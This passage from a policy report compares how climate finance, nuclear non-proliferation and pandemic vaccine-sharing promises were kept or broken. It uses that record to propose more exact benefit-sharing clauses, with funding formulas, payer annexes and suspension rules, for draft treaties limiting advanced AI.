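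In February 2025 a government led by the other main party announced a further cut, to 0.3% by 2027, to pay for defence. The change of party did not restore the money, although a change of party in the United States had partly done so.

Britain has not cancelled its pledge to the Green Climate Fund's current round, which runs from 2024 to 2027. By the end of July 2026, about 65% of the way through that period, it had paid £655 million of £1.62 billion, or 40%. Germany had paid half of its €2 billion. Neither country is in arrears, because donors can pay the rest in later instalments, but Britain still has to pay almost £970 million from a shrinking aid budget.

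Germany had also promised in 2021 to raise its yearly climate finance to €6 billion by 2025. It passed that amount in 2022 but then fell back, and *Multilateral climate funds* (Eckstein 2026) reports that it missed the 2025 target. Germany remains one of the largest climate donors, and by ODI's count it paid well over its fair share in 2023. The shortfall was unlike the American withdrawal in both scale and intent, but a recipient that had planned around €6 billion a year would still have to adjust.

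### Which protections held?

Payment in advance is the only protection that has clearly survived a complete reversal. The Green Climate Fund kept all $2 billion the United States had paid, including $500 million paid in Obama's last week in office. Money already paid also delays the effect of later cuts. Eckstein reports a calculation that the UN climate funds could use existing resources to meet the 2024 goal of tripling their yearly payments by 2030. If payments then kept rising to $8.4 billion in 2035, the funds would need another $2 billion to $3 billion a year.

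The Green Climate Fund encourages early payment by giving donors extra credit for it. The fund counts Austria's $172.9 million contribution to the current round, for example, as $180.1 million. Austria and Sweden had deposited their full contributions by July 2026, so a new government in either country could no longer cancel that pledge. But donors can reasonably object that paying early deprives them of a means of pressing the fund to spend the money well.

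Having many donors helped the Green Climate Fund after the American reversal of 2017. The United States pledged nothing to the fund's next round, but Britain, Germany and Sweden each doubled their contributions in their own currencies. Confirmed pledges from all donors except the United States rose from $7.3 billion to $9.9 billion, more than the first round had raised including American money. Some of these governments might have increased their contributions even without the American reversal.

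Having many donors offers less protection when several cut back together, as they have since 2025. The Global Environment Facility has dozens of donors, but its latest replenishment raised about $3.9 billion, down from $5.3 billion. It also offers less protection when one donor gives most of the money. KEDO received money for oil from 24 countries and a European agency, but the United States had supplied 64% of it by mid-1999. Once Washington wanted the oil to stop, the other members did not replace its share.

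Japan had given KEDO $19 million to use as security for loans, which let the consortium keep buying oil while it waited for contributions. Interest on all its borrowing had cost KEDO about $4 million by mid-1999. Such a reserve can cover late payments but not the permanent loss of a donor.

Promissory notes should be safer than pledges because the fund can present them for payment, but the American reversal did not show what happens if a new government refuses to honour one. Funds such as the Green Climate Fund, which count notes together with cash, may therefore be less protected than they appear.

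A legislature can also appropriate money that remains available for several years. This prevents a gap when a budget is late, but it does not protect the money from a government that opposes the spending, because a later Congress can cancel funds that the Treasury has not yet paid out. Congress had already appropriated, under Biden, the $437 million that the White House moved to take back in 2025.

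A levy avoids the annual vote. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, the Adaptation Fund received and sold 2% of the credits issued to emission-cutting projects in developing countries. The American reversals did not affect this income, because the United States never joined the protocol. But the price of credits collapsed. Two credits would bring in $40 at $20 each, but only $1 at 50 cents each. *Climate Funds Pledge Tracker* (Thwaites, 2026) puts the fund's income from the levy at $222 million, compared with $1.9 billion in donors' pledges. The fund will also receive 5% of the proceeds from a new carbon market under the Paris Agreement, but that income will also depend on how many credits companies and governments want to buy.

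## How did unmet promises affect later negotiations?

Recipients usually have to bargain again with the governments that disappointed them, so any effect of a broken promise should appear in the next agreement. After donors missed the climate finance deadline, developing countries demanded far more money and closer scrutiny of donors, but they did not obtain national shares or a minimum for grants. Slow disarmament seems to have harmed nuclear talks more than complaints about peaceful technology did. Unequal access to COVID-19 vaccines had the clearest effect, because developing countries obtained a percentage of future production in the text of the Pandemic Agreement, which is not yet open for signature.

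### How to recognise distrust

Suppose a new limit would cost a country $100 million and donors offer to compensate it. If the country is sure they will pay, a promise of $100 million is enough. If it expects only 80% of the money to arrive, it needs a promise of $125 million:

smallest acceptable promise = cost of the new duty ÷ share the recipient expects to receive

A broken promise should reduce how much of the next promise a recipient expects to receive, and so lead it to demand more. The recipient could instead make its new obligations conditional on payment, refuse to extend its old ones, or insist on a payment formula and binding text.

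A government's statement that it has lost trust is much weaker evidence, because a government that fully expects to be paid can still get better terms by claiming to have doubts. Lange, Löschel and colleagues surveyed people involved in climate policy for *On the self-interested use of equity in international climate negotiations* (2010). They found that the costs a region would face under different fairness rules could largely explain which rules respondents thought it supported. Appeals to trust may be just as self-interested.

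A government's demand is stronger evidence that an unmet promise affected later negotiations if it would fix the specific fault in that promise, if the government first made it after the promise failed, or if the government gives up something else it wants in order to pursue the demand.

Experiments suggest that the kind of failure also matters. In *Promises and lies* (2006), Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow found that people who had been let down in a laboratory game regained their trust after seeing repeated reliable behaviour. People who had also been deceived never fully regained it, even after an apology and a new promise. If governments react similarly, several years of on-time payments could restore trust after a late one, but less fully among recipients who think the donors inflated their figures. Governments may well react differently, though, because a diplomat follows instructions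 and may have replaced the person who heard the original promise.

### A larger climate goal with familiar gaps

Developed countries missed their goal of $100 billion a year in climate aid in 2020 and 2021. *Rich countries meet climate aid goal* (Weise, 2026) reports that the delay "stoked tensions" at later climate conferences. Governments had already agreed in Paris in 2015 to set a new goal before 2025, with $100 billion a year as the floor, so the delay did not cause them to negotiate a new one.

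Unmet promises affected the climate finance negotiations in Baku in November 2024. Developing countries had asked for $1.3 trillion a year. The decision includes that figure only as a call on "all actors", public and private. Developed countries agreed to take the lead in mobilising at least $300 billion a year by 2035, as Down To Earth's *COP31 adopts climate finance work programme* explains.

| | 2009 goal | 2024 goal |
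|---|---|---|
| Amount per year | $100 billion | At least $300 billion |
| Deadline | 2020, later extended to 2025 | 2035 |
| Who must act | Developed countries jointly | Developed countries "taking the lead"; others may contribute voluntarily |
| National shares | None | None |
| Development banks | Only developed countries' share counts | Governments may count all of the banks' climate finance |
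| Minimum for grants | None | None |
| Adjustment for inflation | None | None |

The new climate finance goal is less ambitious than a tripling suggests. Assuming inflation of 2% a year, $300 billion in 2035 would be worth about $241 billion in 2024 prices. That is about two thirds more than the original $100 billion, set in 2009, which is worth about $146 billion in 2024 prices. To reach the new goal, climate finance would have to grow by about 7% a year from its 2024 level, compared with 11% a year from 2016 to 2024.

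The new target is even easier to meet because it allows all of the development banks' climate finance to count. Under that rule, the 2024 total would have been $157.5 billion instead of $136.7 billion, more than half of the target, without any donor paying more. Donors can answer that China and other developing countries also own shares in these banks, and that the target was meant to recognise a wider group of contributors.

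Several governments objected as soon as the conference president declared the decision adopted. India's delegate complained that he had not let her speak first, and called the document an "optical illusion". Nigeria and Bolivia also attacked it. Earlier that day, negotiators for the least developed countries and small island states had walked out of a meeting on the draft. They came back, and no government prevented the adoption. The governments that objected evidently preferred an inadequate promise to none, especially with Donald Trump about to return to office.

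### From Belém to Antalya

Developing countries then shifted their focus from the size of the finance goal to the binding duty to provide finance under Article 9.1 of the Paris Agreement. They argue that a goal to mobilise money does not replace that duty. In 2025, Bolivia proposed a work programme on the duty on behalf of the Like-Minded Developing Countries, a negotiating bloc that includes India, according to Asianet Newsable's *COP31 Finance Talks Stall as Developing Nations Seek Clear Rules*.

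The conference in Belém, Brazil, that November created a two-year programme, but it covered climate finance in general. Down To Earth's *COP30* reports that the decision mentioned Article 9.1 only in the context of Article 9 as a whole, which also covers private money and voluntary contributions from other countries. A footnote said that the programme would not prejudge how governments carried out the Baku goal.

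At Antalya, Türkiye, in November 2026, negotiators first argued about procedure. The European Union objected to giving the programme its own agenda item, but lost. Developing countries wanted a formal decision on the programme's scope and a timetable running to the 2028 conference. The EU, Britain, Canada, Norway and Switzerland said the Belém decision had already settled these matters and the work should continue into its second year. India also asked for more grants and a fairer division of responsibility among developed countries. The second demand is the most significant, because a central fault of the 2009 promise was that it did not set each country's share.

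Libnanews' *COP31* reports that the final rules provide for written submissions by 28 February 2027, workshops, reports, and reviews in November 2027 and November 2028. Developing countries therefore seem to have won the longer timetable, and Hürriyet Daily News describes the programme as running through 2027–2028. They did not win new money, a fund or a formula, but the programme gives them two more years to ask for these.

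Governments repeated an old mistake with adaptation finance by setting a goal without agreeing on a baseline. In Belém they called for at least a tripling by 2035, after developing countries had asked for 2030. Dialogue Earth's *COP30* describes this as an increase from $40 billion to $120 billion a year, but negotiators in Antalya were still arguing about the starting point. Tripling the 2019 level would give about $61 billion and tripling the 2024 level $104 billion, so a donor could choose the lowest figure and claim to have met the goal.

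It is hard to tell how much of this the missed deadline caused. The formula above predicts the demand for $1.3 trillion, but estimates of need had also risen, and recipients would have asked for more after fifteen years anyway. Conditions on new duties are also weak evidence, because many developing countries made part of their emissions targets depend on outside finance in 2015, five years before the deadline passed.

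The dispute over fossil fuels, which blocked the proposed overall agreement in Antalya, also had causes unrelated to unmet promises. At Belém, the strongest resistance to naming fossil fuels came from the Arab Group, including Saudi Arabia, according to *Agreement on climate finance boost secured at COP30* (Sunday Times, South Africa, 2025). Oil exporters would have reason to oppose such language even if earlier promises had been kept.

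The campaign over Article 9.1 is better evidence of distrust, since it followed donors' failure to pay in full in 2020 and concerns who must provide public money. But it also followed the American withdrawal and large European aid cuts, so developing countries may have been reacting more to the funding they expected to lose after 2025 than to the 2020 shortfall.

### Peaceful technology or disarmament?

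Parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised to cooperate on peaceful nuclear energy in Article IV and to negotiate on disarmament in good faith in Article VI. Both promises were already in dispute at the first review conference in 1975, according to MP-IDSA's *NPT Review Conference 2026*.

States without nuclear weapons had the most leverage in 1995, when the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had been in force for 25 years and its terms required a conference to decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. Indonesia and several other countries wanted successive 25-year periods, which would have given them regular chances to demand results. Most parties preferred an indefinite extension, and the conference adopted it without a vote.

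In return, the nuclear powers made political commitments, which included completing a test-ban treaty by 1996, negotiating a ban on producing material for weapons, and making "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce their arsenals. The parties also endorsed a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. They agreed that non-nuclear members should receive preferential treatment in the peaceful uses of nuclear energy, and that new buyers outside the treaty should have to accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities.

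Despite their disappointment over disarmament, the states without nuclear weapons agreed to extend the treaty. They made a legal concession they could not take back in exchange for commitments that were not legally binding. Their own security gave them good reason to do so, because most of them gained from knowing that their neighbours would not build a bomb. American lobbying also contributed to their decision.

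States mostly failed to fulfill the commitments they made in 1995, when they extended the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely. Negotiators finished the test-ban treaty in 1996, but it has never entered into force. There is still no ban on producing fissile material for weapons and no nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule that recipients must accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities. The non-nuclear states could no longer press for progress by threatening to let the Non-Proliferation Treaty expire, much as Ukraine lost its leverage once it had sent its last warheads to Russia.

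Some states later did more than complain. In 2017, 122 governments voted to adopt a separate treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, despite opposition from the nuclear powers. Brazil will not accept further restrictions, including the stricter inspection rules of the Additional Protocol, without progress on disarmament. These steps also have other explanations. Supporters of the prohibition treaty mostly had no weapons or nuclear alliance to give up, and Brazil wants to protect its enrichment technology and nuclear submarine project from inspectors.

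### The 2026 review conference

The 2026 conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, had warned in an interview beforehand that the treaty could lose its credibility if the conference failed again, though he was seeking a compromise and so had an obvious reason to say this.

The immediate cause of the 2026 conference's failure was a dispute over Iran, not peaceful assistance or disarmament. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, explain that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran can never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. Similarly, the 2015 conference broke down over the Middle East zone, and the 2022 conference over Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian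 nuclear power station. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that review conferences should not focus on regional issues.

This explanation is right about the last day, but it leaves out why so few governments tried to save the document. The nuclear powers had worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from it. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what disappeared or became weaker between the first and last drafts, including criticism of growing arsenals, a successor to the expired American–Russian limits on long-range weapons, and the principle that indefinite extension of the treaty does not imply indefinite possession of the weapons. That principle was a direct response to the bargain of 1995.

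Non-nuclear states had also sought better reporting. Earlier drafts would have required each nuclear power to present a national report in an open discussion in every review cycle. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) says the final draft required these reports only in the next cycle and in a "private plenary". Elbahtimy, who was there, saw widespread indifference to the draft among the treaty's traditional supporters. "Everyone was disappointed, but no one was shedding any metaphorical tears", he writes. This is one observer's impression, but it is consistent with a public complaint by Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa that the nuclear powers had been inflexible.

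The complaints about Article IV concerned money and access. The Non-Aligned Movement's *Statement by the Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026) called for a higher target for the IAEA's Technical Cooperation Fund, to provide "sustainable and predictable" money for the unfunded projects. It demanded an end, "without exception", to nuclear exports to states outside the treaty that do not accept safeguards on their facilities. It also described the older safeguards agreements as the universal standard for inspection, which implies that no member has to accept the Additional Protocol.

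Cameroon wanted assured funding for technical cooperation and regular reviews of any export restrictions, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations (2026). Canada and Norway defended the export controls, and Britain said the treaty gives no separate right to enrich uranium. Governments had been making most of these arguments for decades, and no one blocked the conference over them.

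One likely reason is that members would lose benefits by pressing the complaint further. The Vienna Group of Ten (2024), a group of mostly Western states, says 146 IAEA members have taken part in technical cooperation. A government with a cancer clinic under construction has little to gain from disrupting the programme that supplies it. On disarmament, by contrast, the non-nuclear states had no such benefits to lose.

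BASIC's *A Broken Bargain* (2026) argues that one-sided demands for restraint are eroding the treaty's authority more than any single crisis. The evidence does not fully support this. Non-nuclear states have shown little enthusiasm and resisted new inspection duties, but nearly all have kept their main promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) notes that far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than analysts feared in the 1960s. Only North Korea has announced its withdrawal from the treaty.

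### After COVID-19, a percentage

Developing countries were promised a share of COVID-19 vaccines by COVAX, an international scheme, and not by any treaty. COVAX aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021, but delivered its billionth in January 2022. By the end of 2021, more than 70% of people in high-income countries had received at least one dose, compared with fewer than 10% in low-income countries. When South African scientists quickly reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, many governments banned flights from southern Africa, so the region was penalised for sharing information instead of benefiting from it.

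Within days, WHO's members agreed to negotiate a new treaty. They adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but left the details of its central exchange to an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing. Under that exchange, countries would rapidly share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences. In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would give WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of its production of the relevant vaccines, medicines and tests, as it made them. It would donate at least 10% of its production, and WHO could buy the rest of the 20% at affordable prices.

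This common target is higher and more exact than the influenza framework's menu of commitments, which has secured about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production. Manufacturers made roughly 11 billion doses of COVID-19 vaccine in 2021. If all of them had taken part, a 20% share would have been about 2.2 billion doses, slightly more than COVAX had planned to deliver. But the rule covers only "participating" manufacturers, and negotiators still have to decide which manufacturers those are and what would make them join.

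Negotiators missed the annex's May 2026 deadline and received up to another year, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026). After the July round, Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reported that developed countries wanted users to have anonymous access to genetic sequences. If nobody knows which company downloaded a sequence, it is hard to make that company share its vaccine. Developing countries want users to sign enforceable contracts before getting access. Such contracts would close the influenza framework's gap on sequence data, but they face the same serious objection, that they could slow research in the first days of an outbreak.

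In September the negotiators were still discussing which pathogens to include, which laboratories and databases would take part, and whether to leave out influenza. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), an account from a campaign group that supports stronger benefit sharing, reports that some delegations saw no reason to rush given the stakes. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reports that on 13 November member states again committed to finishing the annex in time for the World Health Assembly of May 2027.

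The demand for benefit sharing led Indonesia to withhold influenza viruses years before COVID-19. Part of the present dispute comes from technology, since genetic sequences can now replace physical samples. The pandemic seems to have changed the scope of benefit sharing and the amount required. Governments extended a rule for one virus to pathogens in general and wrote a percentage into the main text.

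Developing countries would probably gain most from a guaranteed share of vaccines, yet they have let the agreement wait while they argue over how to enforce it. Their willingness to wait is stronger evidence of distrust than any speech. Developed countries are also refusing to compromise, so distrust of past promises explains only part of the delay. Until the annex is finished, no country can sign or ratify the agreement, and no manufacturer owes WHO the 20%.

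## What does the record imply for benefit clauses in AI treaties?

Researchers and campaigners have published several draft treaties to limit advanced AI, but governments have adopted none. The drafts mostly set out limits and inspections in detail and describe the benefits only in general terms. They are closer to Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty than to the ozone treaty's article on finance in how fully they specify who pays, how much and by when, who decides, and what happens if promises aren't kept.

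### What the drafts promise

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a ban on AI systems that take more than a set amount of computing to develop. Under Article VII, each party undertakes to "collaborate in good-faith for the establishment of effective measures" to distribute the benefits of safe AI globally. This is a duty to help design measures, so a party could collaborate in good faith and comply without supplying any benefits. The wording resembles the disarmament promise in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which also refers to good faith and "effective measures". The parties to that treaty have argued about the promise since 1975.

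*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about the dangers of superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people), has no article on sharing benefits. The preamble expresses only a wish to "preserve access to the benefits" of AI. Members' most valuable benefit would be trade. Sales of AI chips between parties would carry a "presumption of approval", and sales to outsiders a presumption of denial. Chipmaking equipment would carry no presumption of approval even between parties, because a new International Superintelligence Agency would first assess the risk of the buyer diverting it or leaving the treaty. These rules resemble the ozone treaty's trade limits, but the draft has no equivalent of that treaty's fund, so a poor country could join and still be unable to afford the chips.

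Under this draft, parties would pay for the agency's regular budget on a scale based on the UN's. Help with capacity-building, including "beneficial uses of safe AI", would depend on voluntary contributions. The IAEA splits its funding in much the same way, but its voluntary fund has a yearly target and a suggested share for each member, and the draft provides neither. Parties would also have no right to use models that others had trained, unless the owner agreed.

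*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes a broad treaty that governments would fill in through later protocols. The paper contains no draft benefit clause. It lists access to AI, global public goods and benefit sharing as objectives and as subjects for possible protocols, but outlines only the safety protocol.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, has proposed an agreement in which the United States and China would lead a coalition and initially form its governing council. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) suggest that "security and access to AI infrastructure for allowed use" could encourage other countries to join, with sanctions where stronger incentives are necessary.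 They do not name a supplier, a quantity or a date. They expect most countries to join mainly because their governments come to understand the danger, which would make the inducement less important.

Governments produced the New Delhi Declaration of 2026 at the India AI Impact Summit, for which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* had proposed benefit-sharing mechanisms. The declaration is not a treaty, so it creates no legal obligations that anyone could fail to meet. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) similarly describes many existing AI initiatives as voluntary commitments or broad principles.

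| Text | Who provides | How much | By when | Who decides | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-cap treaty, Article VII | Every party | No amount | No date | Nobody named | The parties negotiate |
| Book's draft: chip sales | Any willing seller | No quantity | No date | The agency | Buyer can raise a dispute |
| Book's draft: capacity-building | Any party that volunteers | Donor's choice | No date | Each donor | Nothing specified |
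| Book's draft: regular budget | Every party | A share on a UN-based scale | No due date | A conference of all parties | The council can reprimand |
| Framework convention | Left to a protocol | Left to a protocol | Left to a protocol | Left to a protocol | Left to a protocol |

The most exact money clause in the table pays for the agency that would inspect the members.

### Rewriting a vague clause

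Miotti's Article VII is a good one to rewrite because it is complete and short. A first revision replaces the duty to collaborate with a duty to provide something:

> The Parties shall provide developing-country Parties with training, computing time and access to safe AI systems, and with the electricity and internet connections to use them.

The dispute over Article IV is strong evidence that an undefined benefit causes lasting argument, since the parties still disagree about whether it promised projects or technology. It is weak evidence that defining a benefit makes delivery more likely, and Article V defined its benefit fairly well but delivered nothing. Electricity and internet connections are on the list because, as Dennis and colleagues note, about a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access and would gain little from a free model.

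This version still lets each government wait for the others, so the next addition assigns the bill:

> The Parties listed in Annex A shall pay for this assistance through a Fund, each according to the scale in Annex B.

Suggesting how much each country should contribute has the best support of all the changes. The IAEA's voluntary fund, which suggests shares, comes much closer to its target than the Adaptation Fund, which doesn't. But IAEA members also agree on their target, which may explain part of the difference. The former Soviet states' debts to the ozone fund show that setting shares cannot make a government pay when it has no money.

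The clause also needs an amount and a date. A fixed sum would soon be out of date, so the redraft borrows the ozone fund's procedure:

> Every three years an expert panel shall estimate the need, and the Parties shall adopt a budget. Contributions are due on 1 January each year.

The evidence for this is moderate. The procedure gave the ozone fund fairly steady budgets for three decades but did not prevent the cut in new contributions in 2026. An AI panel would also have a harder job, because the ozone experts could calculate costs by multiplying kilograms of a chemical by a price, whereas how much computing is "enough" for Kenya is partly a political choice.

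How to divide the money among recipients is also unsettled. Dennis and colleagues ask whether every state should receive an equal share or whether shares should depend on population. Dividing $1 billion equally among 140 countries would give each $7.14 million, which is $7.14 per person in a country of one million and about half a cent per person in a country of 1.4 billion. If the money were divided by population and the recipient countries had five billion people in total, each country would get 20 cents per person, and the country of one million would get $200,000. The $100 billion climate goal had no rule for dividing the money among countries, and little of it went to the poorest.

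Next comes the question of who controls the spending:

> A Board with equal numbers of payers and recipients shall approve all spending. Without consensus, a decision requires two thirds of the votes, including a majority of each group.

Giving donor and recipient countries equal control over funding probably helped bring China and India into the ozone treaty, but there is little sign that it makes donors pay. Still, donors would have reason to prefer it to the draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which gives every party one vote on the budget and has no separate majority requirement to protect the largest contributors.

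The last addition deals with failure:

> Payers shall deposit three years' contributions before the limits in this Treaty take effect. The Fund shall release each instalment when inspectors confirm that the recipient has met the limits then due.

A few cases, above all American funding of the Green Climate Fund, give good support for paying in advance, but legislatures may refuse to pay three years of contributions at once. Ukraine's exchange of warheads for fuel and the ozone fund's instalments are fairly strong evidence that recipients keep their commitments when each step is matched by a benefit, but not that paying in instalments attracts more money.

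The timing of benefits matters more in an AI treaty than it did in the ozone treaty. Under the book's draft treaty, members would have 120 days to move every large group of AI chips into monitored facilities. A recipient would give up most of its leverage within those four months, possibly before the first yearly contributions arrived. A country that later withdrew would have to surrender or disable those chips during its 12-month notice period, so it could hardly threaten to leave as India did with the ozone treaty.

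Under the redraft, a country that doesn't receive its promised payment must still follow the treaty's limits. The drafters fear that one dangerous AI system could harm everybody, so suspending the limits would punish countries that weren't responsible for the missed payment, much as it would have under the ozone treaty.

### Who would pay $1 billion a year?

Annex A would probably be the hardest part to negotiate. The table shows four ways to divide a hypothetical budget of $1 billion a year, ten times what the United States pledged in 2024 through its Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI. Under the UN scale, the United States would pay 22%, China about 20% and Germany about 6%. The ozone formula uses the same scale but exempts developing countries. In the third method, only the United States and China count as hosts of leading developers, and they split the bill in proportion to their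 UN shares. The fourth uses invented figures for leading companies' AI revenues, which total $200 billion: $150 billion for American companies, $40 billion for Chinese companies and $10 billion for companies in other countries, none of them in Germany.

| $ million a year | UN scale | Ozone formula | Hosts of leading developers | Company revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 220 | 220 | 524 | 750 |
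| China | 200 | 0 | 476 | 200 |
| Germany | 60 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| All others | 520 | 680 | 0 | 50 |

National income is the easiest basis to defend, because governments already accept the UN scale for other purposes. But German taxpayers would then help pay to share gains that go mostly to American and Chinese companies.

Charging the host countries places the cost closer to where the profits are made, but it also makes the fund fragile, because either country could remove about half the budget by refusing to pay. The UN's limit of 22% for any one payer would not work, since two payers would then raise only 44% of the budget, or $440 million. The list of payers would also need frequent revision. In January 2025 Dennis and colleagues counted mainly the United States and China as leading AI states, but noted that companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates were trying to catch up.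 A government might play down its leading AI company's position to avoid being charged.

Under the revenue method, companies would pay directly, as influenza manufacturers do. They would owe 0.5% of their AI revenue, or $300 million for a company with $60 billion. Revenue from influenza vaccines is easy to identify, but accountants would have to decide how much of a search engine's advertising revenue comes from AI. A developer that gave its model away might owe almost nothing, even if many people used it.

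Vaccine makers also need the viruses that recipient countries send, whereas AI developers need nothing so specific from most countries. A treaty could create a similar dependence. Under the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft treaty, companies would need the agency's approval to sell chips and do medium-sized training runs, and the agency could charge a fee for that approval. None of the five cases tested such a fee.

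Dennis and colleagues also discuss the Windfall Clause, a 2019 proposal under which companies would promise in advance to give away part of their profits above a very high threshold. Cass-Beggs and colleagues give 1% of world output as an example threshold. World output exceeds $100 trillion, so at that threshold a company would owe nothing until it made more than $1 trillion a year. Companies can also reverse their promises. OpenAI capped its investors' returns and assigned any excess to a non-profit, but it dropped the cap in 2025.

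The other source is a public fund that buys shares in AI companies and distributes the dividends. Once it owned the shares, it would not need a yearly vote. But at a dividend yield of 2%, it would need $50 billion of shares to produce $1 billion a year, and many AI developers pay no dividends.

### China as payer and recipient

China, one of the two leading AI states, receives money from the ozone treaty's fund and pays nothing into it. If drafters copied that treaty's list of developing countries, the United States would help pay for AI assistance to its main competitor, which Congress would almost certainly reject. China may resist any list that places it among the rich countries, because it would expect other treaties to do the same.

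At the IAEA, China pays a large share of the technical cooperation fund and also receives projects. An AI treaty could also let a country both pay and receive, by using one test, such as AI revenue, to decide who pays and another, such as income per person, to decide who receives. Dennis and colleagues point out that China's Global AI Governance Initiative includes support for AI infrastructure in poorer countries, so Beijing may accept a contribution that it can present as leadership.

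The parties should have to reapply whatever test they choose every few years. The 1992 climate convention lists the countries that must provide finance, and more than thirty years later negotiators could only invite others to contribute voluntarily.

### Computing power is not cash

Dennis and colleagues think recipients may value money more than computing or model access of the same price, because they can spend it on whatever they need most. The value of gifts in kind is also easy to overstate. Suppose a cloud company donates computing time that has a list price of $100 million but costs $30 million to supply from spare capacity. The company could report $100 million, just as climate donors report the full value of a loan. The benefit would be smaller still if the recipient had too few engineers to use more than a third of the computing time. The fund could avoid some of this overstatement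 by buying services itself and counting what it paid.

Some of the benefit might have arrived anyway. Free models have already spread to most countries, and a government will not accept burdensome limits in return for something it can download. The gap in access is larger for paid services. In early 2025 a standard ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month, which Dennis and colleagues put at at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. The whole $1 billion would have bought about 4.2 million such subscriptions for a year.

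The value of hardware changes quickly. In 2025, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $500,000, according to the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies draft, so $1 billion would have bought 32,000 of them, without buildings or power. Newer chips would soon make them less attractive, but better algorithms would make them more capable. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which training an AI system to a given level takes a third as much computing each year. If that trend held for four years, a country could use the same chips to train a system that would at first have needed 81 times as many. Chips that were harmless when delivered might therefore become dangerous, a problem the ozone fund did not have with refrigerator factories. Both drafts ban research into better algorithms, which would slow this growth in capability if the ban worked.

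Governments can promise their own money, but private companies own most of the leading models and chips. A state that promised model access would have to buy it, require it by law or persuade the owner to provide it. WHO's influenza contracts with manufacturers are the nearest precedent, and many manufacturers had not signed one by the end of 2022. As with vaccines, a contract with the company would not stop its government from blocking exports.

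Suppliers may also withdraw access for security reasons, some of them good. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* sets out two ways to share a model. The developer could keep control of the model and let users in other countries reach it over the internet, or it could transfer the model to a licensed organisation in each member country to run there. The developer could cut off internet access in an afternoon. A transferred model is nearly as secure for the recipient as money already received, because the supplier can't take it back, but this worries the supplier because someone could misuse the model. The same concern makes nuclear exporters more willing to sell reactors than enrichment plants.

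A broken promise of access could do more harm than an unpaid grant. A government whose tax office or hospital system had come to depend on a foreign model would be worse off losing the model than never having had it, and the supplier could threaten to withdraw access to win concessions on other matters. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* calls for forms of access that do not rely too heavily on American or Chinese control. Dennis and colleagues describe one option, a shared pool of computing modelled on the European physics laboratory CERN, which several governments fund together. The pool would reduce dependence on one government's goodwill but would still need chips from a few suppliers.

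The redraft could add a rule for suspension:

> A supplier may suspend access for up to 30 days to prevent serious harm. After that it shall restore access, obtain the Board's approval, or pay the Fund the cost of a replacement.

The 30-day limit comes from the book's draft, which lets the agency's head change technical limits in an emergency for 30 days before the council must approve the change. No past case shows whether governments would follow such a rule. A supplier government is unlikely to reopen a system it considers dangerous, even if a vote requires it, so recipients could probably get at most payment for a replacement.

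Sharing technology could also make competition worse. Dennis and colleagues cite models in which helping a country that is behind improves its chance of catching up and so gives it a stronger reason to race. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) combines redistribution and technology transfer with preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. That is sensible, but someone has to decide which capabilities are dangerous, and the suppliers will want to make that decision. Narrow tools for health or farming raise fewer of these concerns than general-purpose models, and Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with such tools and with digital infrastructure.

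Finally, the ozone fund paid countries' "agreed incremental costs", which experts could calculate. Most countries have no leading AI developer to close or convert. Under an AI treaty, they would give up the chance of building one later, and nobody can calculate what that chance is worth. A share of leading AI developers' revenue may therefore be a more workable basis for payment than incremental costs.

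### The case for leaving it vague

Drafters may have good reasons to avoid this detail. A dispute over Annex A could delay limits they consider urgent. Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose that governments agree on objectives first and leave contentious subjects, and most new institutions, to protocols. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) also favours a framework with annexes that governments can negotiate, though as an alternative to another declaration of principles. An exact clause might also promise the wrong thing. A guarantee of computing time, for example, could be of little use if cheap models soon ran on phones.

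Postponing the benefit terms has had mixed results. The ozone treaty got its fund and formula three years after a general promise of help, but the climate convention still has no formula, and the Pandemic Agreement's annex remained unfinished in November 2026. The ozone case differed because China and India had not yet joined, so donors still needed something from them. Recipients that accept the limits first and negotiate the benefits later are in a weaker position, as the non-nuclear states were after 1995.

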